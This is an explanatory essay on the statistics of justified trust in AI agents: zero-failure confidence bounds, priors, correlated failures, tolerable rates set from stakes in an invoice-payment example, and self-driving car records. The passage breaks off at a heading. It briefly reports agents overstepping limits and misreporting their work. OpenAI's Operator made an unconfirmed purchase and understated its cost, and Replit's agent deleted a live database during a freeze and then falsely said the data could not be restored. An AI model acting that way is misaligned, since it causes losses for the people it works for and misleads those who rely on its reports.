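# How many interactions a principal needs before justifiably trusting an AI agent

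## What it means to trust an agent with good reason

An AI agent is a software system that carries out work on someone's behalf, such as answering customers, changing code or filing documents, and takes many of the steps without asking. The principal is the person or organisation that hands over the work and bears the loss if it goes wrong. A cautious principal starts by checking everything, but this can take as much time as the agent saves, so the principal must eventually decide whether to continue. If a reviewer has checked 100 of the agent's tasks and found no mistakes, is the principal justified in no longer checking?

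Completing 100 tasks without a failure is good evidence that an agent isn't bad, but only weak evidence that it is excellent. An agent that failed on more than about 3% of such tasks would complete 100 in a row less than 5% of the time, so the principal can rule out failure rates above 3% with 95% confidence. The run doesn't rule out lower rates, since an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks would complete its first hundred without a failure nine times out of ten. The principal can therefore stop at 100 tasks if a 3% failure rate would be acceptable. It probably is for sorting newsletters, but it is not for deleting customer records.

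Doctors have long faced the same problem. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* opens with a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to beds without cardiac monitors and sees no cardiac arrest among the first 100. The risk is evidently low, but it may not be zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule of thumb for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, its risk could still be as high as 3/n. For 100 patients that is 3%, the same figure as for the agent.

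### Trust, reliance and justified trust

In everyday speech, "trusting" an agent can mean a feeling, a habit or a judgement about evidence. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means accepting the agent's work without checking it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because it is too much trouble to set up, and a busy principal may stop checking an agent they have doubts about.

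Researchers often blur this distinction when they measure trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies of well-matched trust and studies of well-matched reliance largely use the same measures, such as how often people follow the AI's predictions. These measures record what people did, but not what they believed or whether they had grounds for believing it.

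Justified trust requires grounds. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in how well the system does its job could change the trust. Someone who trusts an agent because its messages are courteous would trust a worse agent with the same manners, so that trust is unwarranted even if the agent happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the related point that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, since people can correctly trust a system by luck.

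Suppose the test is applied to a record of 100 tasks with no failures. An agent that fails on 5% of tasks would have failed at least once in 100 with a probability of 99.4%, so a principal who concludes from the record that the agent fails less than 5% of the time is responding to how good the agent is. Concluding that it fails less than 0.1% of the time would be mostly guessing, because an agent slightly worse than that would very likely have left the same record.

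*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* also ties trust to a "contract", a statement of what the system should do. An agent can keep one contract and break another, so a hundred correct calculations are no evidence that it keeps the figures confidential, unless someone also checked that.

### Calibrated trust and its two errors

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when pilots left the autopilot in charge while it flew an Airbus A320 into the ground, or when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Disuse is less dangerous, but a principal who trusts an AI agent too little wastes hours reviewing its work and finding no problems.

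For systems that give advice, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the two errors as accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. A high acceptance rate is therefore not a sign of good calibration, because people who accept everything from an accurate system will get good results without showing that they can tell a good answer from a bad one. The same is true of a principal who approves all of an agent's work without checking it, and the results will look fine until the first serious failure.

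Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. A short record gives poor resolution among good agents, because failure rates of one in a thousand and one in ten thousand look nearly the same over 100 tasks. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function and time. A principal whose trust is highly specific might trust an agent's summaries more than its calculations, and lower that trust when conditions change.

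They also sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record is evidence of performance. Engineers of older safety-critical systems could rely heavily on process, because they could verify the design. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out that most of the established methods for verifying a design can't be used with machine learning, so trust has to depend more on performance in use. The same is true of agents built on language models, which is why the length of the track record matters so much.

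### The constant-rate model

Turning an agent's record into a number requires a model of how failures arise. The simplest model treats the work as a series of interactions, each a unit of delegated work that someone can judge a success or a failure. Every interaction has the same probability p of failing, and the outcome of one does not affect the probability of failure in any other. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli process, and coin tosses are the standard example. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, the chances are as follows.

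| True failure rate | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening, which can be found by reading such a table backwards. After 100 clean interactions, the bound is 2.95%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives 5.8% after 50 clean trials and 13.9% after 20.

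Real agents don't fit either of the model's two assumptions well. One is a constant rate, which requires the agent and its conditions to stay the same. Zhao and colleagues apply it to a "finalised" car on unchanging roads, but concede that manufacturers keep updating their cars during testing. Principals and suppliers also change AI agents, by switching the model, rewording an instruction or adding a tool.

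An agent's chance of success also varies widely from task to task. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted each of 150 tasks eight times and succeeded in 68% of the runs. If every run had had the same 68% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded all eight times on about 7 tasks. It did so on 77, and it failed all eight times on 28. This variation is a problem when the record consists of easy tasks and the principal then delegates hard ones. It does no harm if the checked tasks are drawn at random from the same mix as the future ones, because p is then the average chance of success over that mix.

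A hundred interactions provide less evidence about an agent's average success rate if they are ten tasks done ten times each than if they are 100 different tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require tools and several steps. With GPT-5, about three quarters of the variation in outcomes on the two easier levels was between questions, and a quarter was between repeated runs of the same question. At that ratio, ten tasks run ten times each estimate the agent's average success rate about as precisely as 13 different tasks run once each.

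That is one of several ways interactions can fail to be independent. *Physical AI* lists shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons why robot trials may fail together. *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, runs several automatic checks on each piece of work. For 12 of 15 models, the failed checks clustered, so that a piece of work tended either to pass every check or to fail at least four. For leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the clustering on easy and intermediate tasks persisted after an adjustment for difficulty. A principal who counted each check as a separate interaction would think the agent's record was several times longer than it is.

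An agent's failures can also resemble one another. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes a 500-task run in which an agent failed 142 times, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure, even though the system was drawing lessons from its mistakes. That count depends on a cut-off the researchers chose for how similar two error descriptions had to be, as scored by software. But the pattern is consistent with an agent that has a limited number of weak spots, and a clean run on tasks that never test a weak spot is no evidence about it. Like the other departures from the simple model, this correlation between interactions raises the number a principal needs, so the model's bound is the best case.

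### What 95% confidence does and does not mean

Reading the bound as a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below 3% is a very common mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. People at every level of training misread statistical results, and often thought a confidence interval contained the true value with the stated probability.

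The confidence bound means that a record this clean would be unlikely if the agent's failure rate were above 3%. The principal wants to know how likely it is that the agent is bad, given the record. Answering that requires a prior, which is what the principal had reason to believe about the failure rate before the record began. Zhao and colleagues write that the two notions of confidence have "radically different meanings", and a small calculation supports this.

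Suppose two principals each think their agent fails either once in a thousand tasks or three times in a hundred. The first has seen good test results for similar agents and gives the worse failure rate a 10% chance. The second bought from an unknown supplier and gives it a 90% chance. Both then see 100 tasks without a failure, so they get the same confidence bound on the failure rate. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the first principal now has a 0.6% chance of having the worse agent, while the second still has a 32% chance.

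A neutral prior does not avoid the issue, because there are several and they give different answers when the data contain no failures. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, then after 100 tasks without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is 1 in 102. Under the Jeffreys prior, also a standard neutral choice, it is 1 in 202. Zhao and colleagues warn that a mathematically convenient prior can introduce unjustified assumptions, and that the conclusion is very sensitive to them after a run without failures.

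It is also unsafe to treat the bound itself as a cautious estimate. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026), who built a tool that holds an agent's actions for human approval, consider the case of ten clean approvals. The bound is 25.9%, but if all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is only 8.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using such upper bounds in later decisions can backfire, and that it is better to be candid about what one knows than to be conservative. That seems right for a decision about one particular agent. The bound is still useful as a standing rule because it needs no prior. Under the model's assumptions, if a principal sets the length of the run in advance, an agent whose failure rate is above the ceiling will pass at most 5% of the time.

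### What fixes the number

How many interactions a principal needs depends first on the tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which delegating is still worth it. For 95% confidence, the number of interactions needed without a failure is roughly three divided by that rate, or about 30 for a tolerable rate of 10% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The confidence level matters less. After 100 tasks without a failure, raising it from 95% to 99% raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3% to 4.5%. Evidence the principal already has can matter a great deal, as the two principals above show.

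How much a clean record shows also depends on how well the reviewer notices failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a reviewer catches only half of an agent's failures, 100 apparently clean tasks are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, twice the limit for a reviewer who catches every failure. Taneja and Weber note that when a person rejects bad actions before they take effect and only the approved ones count, a clean run may be evidence about the reviewer more than about the agent.

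All of these vary with the task and the principal, so no single number of interactions fits every case. Taneja and Weber note that a two-person startup and a regulated bank may have different tolerances for the same software change. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists task features that affect how much assurance delegation needs, including how serious and reversible a failure would be and how easy the result is to verify. Seriousness and reversibility affect the failure rate a principal can tolerate, while verifiability affects the share of failures that are detected.

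People seem to trust an agent more with some tasks than with others, even without statistics. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used one agent for five everyday tasks and rated how much they wanted to approve its actions beforehand. On a five-point scale, the average was 4.65 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, including a high-stakes check of coursework that the students could verify themselves. The group was small, all of them studied computer science, and the email differed from the other tasks in more than one way. Still, a single score for the agent would have hidden the difference between the email and the other tasks.

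In extreme cases, a principal may need no interactions at all, or no number may be enough. If a computer can check a mathematical proof completely, the principal needs no track record from whoever wrote it. Taneja and Weber sort an agent's actions into 33 classes and never exempt 13 of them from control, including destructive commands and access to credentials, arguing that a clean record can't make an unrecoverable action recoverable. That is a policy choice, and a principal who can quantify the loss can still set a tolerable failure rate, though it may take years to collect enough interactions to show that the agent meets it.

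## Deciding what counts as an interaction, a failure and an acceptable rate

Setting a tolerable failure rate requires figures about the work. An imaginary company, for example, has an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices. For each invoice, the agent reads the document, matches it to an order, picks the cost code for recording the expense in the accounts, looks up the supplier's bank details and sends the payment. It handles 200 invoices a day and saves $4 of a clerk's time on each. The company spends $50 correcting a wrong cost code and loses $20,000 on average when a payment goes to the wrong account.

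### Choosing the unit

The company could count actions, invoices or whole days. The agent handles 200 invoices a day, with five actions per invoice, so 20 working days without a misdirected payment is also a clean record of 4,000 invoices or 20,000 actions. The 95% upper bounds on the failure rate are about 14% per day, 0.075% per invoice and 0.015% per action. If failures are independent, these bounds are equivalent, because a 0.015% chance of failure on each of five actions gives about 0.075% per invoice, and 0.075% on each of 200 invoices gives about 14% per day.

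A failure rate measured in one unit can't be compared directly with a tolerance set in another. Suppose the company could accept one misdirected payment in 10,000 invoices, or 0.01%. A bound of 0.015% per action looks close to that, but if each invoice takes five actions, the bound per invoice is 0.075%, which is seven and a half times the tolerance.

Counting small units also overstates the evidence when failures come in clusters, as the failed checks did in *CLASHarness*. If a corrupted supplier list would misdirect every payment on the day it arrived, 200 correct payments on one day are little better than one as evidence about corrupted lists, so the company should count days for that risk. For most other failures the invoice is the natural unit, because the saving and the losses both occur per invoice and a reviewer can judge each one on its own.

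The choice of unit can also determine whether a failure is counted. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find him a cheaper internet plan. Operator reported a plan for $13 a month. The page offered a plan for $13 less than he was paying, but Operator had missed the minus sign. When Fowler asked for the full price, it gave the right total and pointed out that the price would rise after an introductory period. He counted the session as a success, but a count of actions would include a failure. The session succeeded partly because Fowler noticed that $13 was suspiciously low.

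### What counts as a failure

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition assumes people agree on what a failure is, which tasks the system will meet and what conditions it will work in. The paper argues that none of this is settled for a general-purpose agent. Such an agent may meet any web page or instruction, and the software around it keeps changing. The invoice company has an easier job because its agent does only one kind of work, but it still has to write down what it will count as a failure.

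An agent can produce the correct result and still fail. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking as the caller wanted but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so no harm follows, but someone who guessed a reference could change a booking the same way. The invoice agent would make a similar mistake if it accepted a supplier's new bank details without confirming them, even if the details turned out to be genuine. The company should record skipped checks as a separate kind of failure, and it can estimate what they cost. If one skipped check in 100 led to a misdirected payment, each skipped check would cost $200 on average.

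Accuracy scores usually leave such failures out. Fowler also asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. It bought a dozen without asking him, for $31.43 including fees and a tip, and then reported the total as $19.68. OpenAI told him that Operator, which was designed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, had fallen short of its safeguards. *Computer Use Gains Momentum* reports that, at Operator's launch, its underlying model had completed 87% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test of work on websites. That figure doesn't measure how often the agent spends money without permission.

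A more serious case came in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did so himself. In a tally of finished and unfinished tasks, the deletion would count as one failure, the same as making a button the wrong colour.

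In both incidents, the agent's account of what it had done was wrong. A principal who relied on such accounts to count failures would miss some, and the missed failures would still cost money.

### Why one failure rate is not enough

Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that are each 80% accurate. One occasionally misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which takes seconds to fix. The other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that engineers needed hours to rebuild. No one would treat the two as interchangeable despite their equal accuracy.

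A less accurate agent can be the better choice if its failures cost less. Suppose a company saves $4 on each invoice it delegates, before counting the cost of failures. One agent gets 99% of invoices right, but a tenth of its failures are payments to the wrong account. Its failures cost an average of $20.45 per invoice handled, so the company loses $16.45 on each one. Another agent gets only 95% right, but all its failures are wrong cost codes. These cost an average of $2.50 per invoice handled, so the company comes out $1.50 ahead on each one.

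Aviation regulators class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set a target rate for each class. The target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours. AI developers have begun to sort failures too. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* reports that, before safeguards, the agent made errors on 13% of standard tasks and serious errors, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5%. Asking the user to confirm critical actions cut these rates by about 90%, which would still leave a serious error in roughly one task in 200. OpenAI aimed for a later version of Operator to ask before buying anything or sending an email, and to refuse all banking transactions.

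The invoice company needs only two classes of failure at first. Failures belong in the same class if they cost about the same and a reviewer would find them in the same way. More classes make the prices more accurate, but the company has to gather evidence about each one.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, set out to measure aspects of reliability that accuracy scores leave out. They took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics.

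| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaviour on repeated runs of one task | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Performance when conditions change | Under tool failures; under changed data formats; under reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is informative | Calibration (80% confidence means 80% success); discrimination (more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones); Brier score, which combines the two |
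| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Share of tasks with no violation; severity of violations |

The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran them on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They excluded another 24 airline tasks because those contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

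Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores online, has since added newer models, and the pattern held. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The update also fixed a problem that had let agents find GAIA's answers, both in a file they could access and on websites that host copies of the test. It also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree. A task now scores (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36 instead of zero.

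An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1 on this formula. This is deliberate, because consistent failures are easier to manage. If the invoice agent always miscodes one supplier's invoices, the company can send those to a clerk, but it can't do that with errors scattered at random. The overall score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, is therefore not a failure rate. It can improve slowly even as serious failures become rarer, and the most recent models did break fewer rules. The researchers also acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective and that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do.

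They leave safety out of the average because severe failures are rare and would barely change it. An agent that does the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99 for safety. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, that harm would lower the overall score by only 0.0025. They report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

That only helps people who look at the separate figure. Two agents near the top of Princeton's table have accuracies of 79% and 80%. One broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and the other in about 1%, yet the first ranks slightly higher for overall reliability.

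The safety scores are also too coarse to set a tolerable rate. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the transcripts and graded the errors, and the researchers converted the grades into weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so four tasks with a mild violation count as much as one with a severe violation. For the invoice company, one misdirected payment costs as much as 400 wrong cost codes. A general scale is reasonable for comparing models, but a principal deciding whether to delegate needs weights that reflect its own losses. Wrong charges and refunds were the study's most common violations on τ-bench, which suggests that an invoice company should look for similar errors first.

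### Deriving the tolerable rate from the stakes

Let g be what the principal gains from delegating one task, before counting failures. For each class of failure, let p be its rate and L the average loss when it happens. Delegating pays, on average, as long as

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … < g

With a single class of failure, the highest rate worth tolerating is g/L. For the invoice company, wrong cost codes alone would use up the $4 at 8%, and misdirected payments alone would do so at 1 in 5,000. The company can't allow both rates at once, so it has to divide the $4 between the two kinds of failure. Suppose it tolerates wrong cost codes on 2% of invoices and misdirected payments on 1 in 10,000.

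| Failure | Loss | Break-even rate if it were the only failure | Tolerable rate | Average cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost code | $50 | 8% | 2% | $1 |
| Payment to the wrong account | $20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $2 |

An agent that fails exactly this often leaves the company a net gain of $1 per invoice, or $200 a day. The company could divide the $4 differently and still gain $1, for example by allowing wrong cost codes on 4% of invoices and halving the allowed rate of misdirected payments. But rare failures take longer to rule out, so it makes sense to spend more of the $4 on them.

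L is usually the weak point of this calculation. Suppose 99 misdirected payments in 100 cost $10,000 each, and the other costs $1 million because nobody notices it for months. The average is about $20,000. A company that had seen only a dozen misdirected payments would probably have seen none of the expensive ones, so it would estimate the average at $10,000 and tolerate twice the failure rate it should.

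The gain also depends on how much checking remains. If a clerk still spends $3 worth of time checking each invoice, the company saves only $1, and failures at the tolerable rates would cost three times that. A principal can also make delegation worthwhile by capping the loss instead of proving a lower failure rate, much as Replit separated development databases from live ones after the deletion.

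### Matching the person who does the job now

When a loss is hard to price, such as the harm from leaking a customer's personal details, the principal can avoid estimating it by requiring the agent to fail no more often than the person who does the work today. If the clerk picks the wrong cost code on 1% of invoices and misdirects one payment in 40,000, those become the agent's tolerable rates. This standard is stricter than breaking even, because an agent that only matches the clerk still saves the full $4.

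The earlier calculation included the cost of the agent's mistakes but not the cost of the clerk's, which is $1 per invoice at these rates. Unless the $4 already allows for the clerk's mistakes, the agent is worth $1 more per invoice than it seemed.

Few organisations know how often their staff fail, however, and the rarest failures are the hardest to measure. A clerk who handles 200 invoices a day and misdirects one in 40,000 makes that mistake about once every 200 working days, so even several years of records would give only a rough estimate. Benchmarks sometimes include a human score, and people typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly, but that score again measures accuracy and not the severity of errors. Even if an agent matches the clerk's failure rate, it will misdirect ten times as many payments if it handles ten times as many invoices.

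### Limiting the chance of any disaster

The company pays 50,000 invoices a year, so even at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it should expect five misdirected payments a year. The chance of a year with none is less than 1%. The net gain averages $50,000 a year, but the company has a 13% chance of eight or more misdirected payments in a year, which would result in a net loss.

When a single failure could bankrupt the principal or injure someone, the principal needs more assurance than an average gain. It can set ε, the highest acceptable chance of any such failure over N planned tasks. If each task independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For small ε, keeping that chance below ε requires p to be no more than about ε/N. To have at most a 5% chance of a misdirected payment in a year, the invoice company would need a failure rate of about one in a million,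 a hundredth of the rate it derived from the stakes. Keeping the same 5% limit over two years would halve the required rate.

General accuracy targets can therefore mislead. In *New Paper*, a summary of the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that agents working on their own in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of between 99.9% and 99.999% before how they fail stops mattering. The invoice company needs only 98% accuracy for cost codes, but even 99.999% accuracy in directing payments would leave a 39% chance of at least one misdirected payment in a year. The company can absorb a few losses of $20,000, so it keeps its tolerable rates of 2% for wrong cost codes and 1 in 10,000 for misdirected payments.

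## How long a clean record must be

Once the principal has set a tolerable failure rate, a short formula gives the number of interactions needed. The invoice company needs a much longer clean record for payments than for cost codes, because it tolerates wrong cost codes 200 times more often than misdirected payments.

### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the tolerable failure rate and C the confidence the principal wants, such as 95%. An agent that fails at exactly the rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of a clean record, and the principal wants that chance to be no more than 1 − C:

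(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C)

Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The shortest record that will do is therefore

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a tolerable rate of 2% and 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.98) is −0.0202. Dividing one by the other gives 148.3, so the principal needs 149 interactions. An agent that fails on more than 2% of interactions is even less likely to complete them all.

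When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so at 95% confidence n is about 3/p. This "rule of three" is the surgeons' 3/n rule rearranged to give n. It slightly overestimates n, giving 150 here instead of 149. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

| Tolerable failure rate | Clean interactions for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
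| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% lengthens the required record by about half, and lowering it to 90% shortens the record by less than a quarter. These figures use no prior evidence about the agent and assume a constant failure rate, independent interactions and a reviewer who catches every failure.

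### A day for cost codes, seven months for payments

At 200 invoices a day, a clerk can finish the 149 checks for the 2% tolerance within a day if the agent makes no coding mistakes. Spreading the checks over a few weeks would be wiser, because one day's invoices may come from an unusual mix of suppliers.

The company needs 29,956 invoices without a misdirected payment, or about 150 working days, to rule out a misdirection rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher. After the first 149 invoices, it could rule out only rates above 2%. Misdirecting 2% of payments would cost an average of $400 per invoice, a hundred times what the agent saves. The clerk can therefore stop checking cost codes long before it is safe to stop checking bank details.

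Stricter standards take longer still. The company would need about 120,000 clean invoices, or nearly 600 working days, to show that the agent misdirects payments no more often than the clerk, who does so once in 40,000 invoices. It would take 60 years to establish a rate of one in a million, which would keep the chance of any misdirected payment in a year to about 5%. A large principal can learn about rare failures from its own records when a small one can't. A company with 2,000 invoices a day could test the 1-in-10,000 tolerance in 15 working days.

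### Good agents that fail the test

The zero-failure test keeps out bad agents, but it also rejects many good ones. An agent that misdirects one payment in 20,000, half the tolerable rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 29,956 invoices without a failure. An agent as careful as the clerk has a 47% chance, and one that fails at a tenth of the tolerable rate has a 74% chance.

Rejecting a good agent costs money too. The test would usually reject an agent that misdirects payments at half the tolerable rate and miscodes 2% of invoices, even though the company would gain $2 per invoice, or $100,000 a year, by using it.

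The company can reject fewer good agents by checking a longer record and allowing some failures in it. In n interactions, an agent with a failure rate of p fails np times on average. For small p, the chance of no failures is close to e^(−np), and the chance of exactly one is close to np × e^(−np). If the company allows one failure, these two chances must add up to no more than 5%, which requires np to be at least 4.74. The same method gives 6.30 for two failures and 7.75 for three. Dividing any of these values of np by the tolerable failure rate gives the required number of interactions.

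| Failures allowed | Multiplier at 95% confidence | Invoices for a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 | Working days | Chance of passing at half the tolerable rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 150 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 237 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 315 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 77,500 | 388 | 46% | 99% |

Allowing a single failure makes an excellent agent much more likely to pass, but a good agent still fails the test more often than not. To give an agent with half the tolerable failure rate about an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to check 194,000 invoices over nearly four years and allow up to 12 misdirected payments. It also has to decide how many failures to allow before the test starts, because extending the test after a failure gives bad agents extra chances to pass.

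### The forecast for self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show they are safe. They treated each mile as one interaction. Google's test fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, with 11 crashes and no deaths.

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement is only 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because human drivers have far more of those.

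Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below the human rate. With x deaths, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A principal deciding whether to delegate usually needs to know only whether the error rate is below an acceptable limit. The invoice company wants to know that its agent misdirects fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments, and whether the true rate is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 30,000 matters much less.

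Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a self-driving fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers by a given margin. A fleet with a death rate 20% lower would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference, and one with a rate only 5% lower would need 215 billion. They concluded that, before releasing the cars to the public, developers could not prove by test-driving alone that the cars would cause fewer deaths or injuries.

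### What Waymo's record can settle

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The 2016 arithmetic was correct, but the fleet grew far beyond 100 cars. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* puts the fleet at roughly 3,000 cars, and Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months.

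Waymo drove these miles after it had decided to release the cars. It bases that decision on a safety case, which combines test results with an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The track record could only confirm the decision afterward, and other road users shared the risk while the evidence accumulated. The invoice company can avoid this problem by having a clerk check each payment before it goes out.

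Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a 95% reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo had three. With three failures the multiplier is 7.75, so if the benchmark is right, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's true rate is at most 7.75/58, or about 13%, of the human rate, a reduction of at least 87%.

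*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained that a fleet needs fewer miles to measure minor crashes than severe ones, because minor crashes are more common, and fewer miles to detect a large difference from human drivers than a small one. At the time, Waymo had 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest classes of collision but not in the severe ones.

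The table below applies the zero-failure formula to each severity. Its first three rows use Waymo's figures. For fatal crashes, the human rate comes from an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways.

| Outcome of the crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash, at 95% confidence | Expected from human drivers in 271.3 million miles | Waymo's count |
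|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | about 440 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | about 58 | 3 |
| Death | 0.022 | 136 million | about 6 | at least 2 |

The combined record for the five areas easily settles the first three comparisons, but results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. Over the same distance in Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten, so a clean record would be extremely unlikely at the human rate. In Austin they would have had between three and four, with about a 3% chance of having none. In Atlanta they would have had about two, with a 15% chance of having none. The same 100% reduction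 is therefore strong evidence in Los Angeles, adequate evidence in Austin and weak evidence in Atlanta.

### Whether deaths alone can be compared

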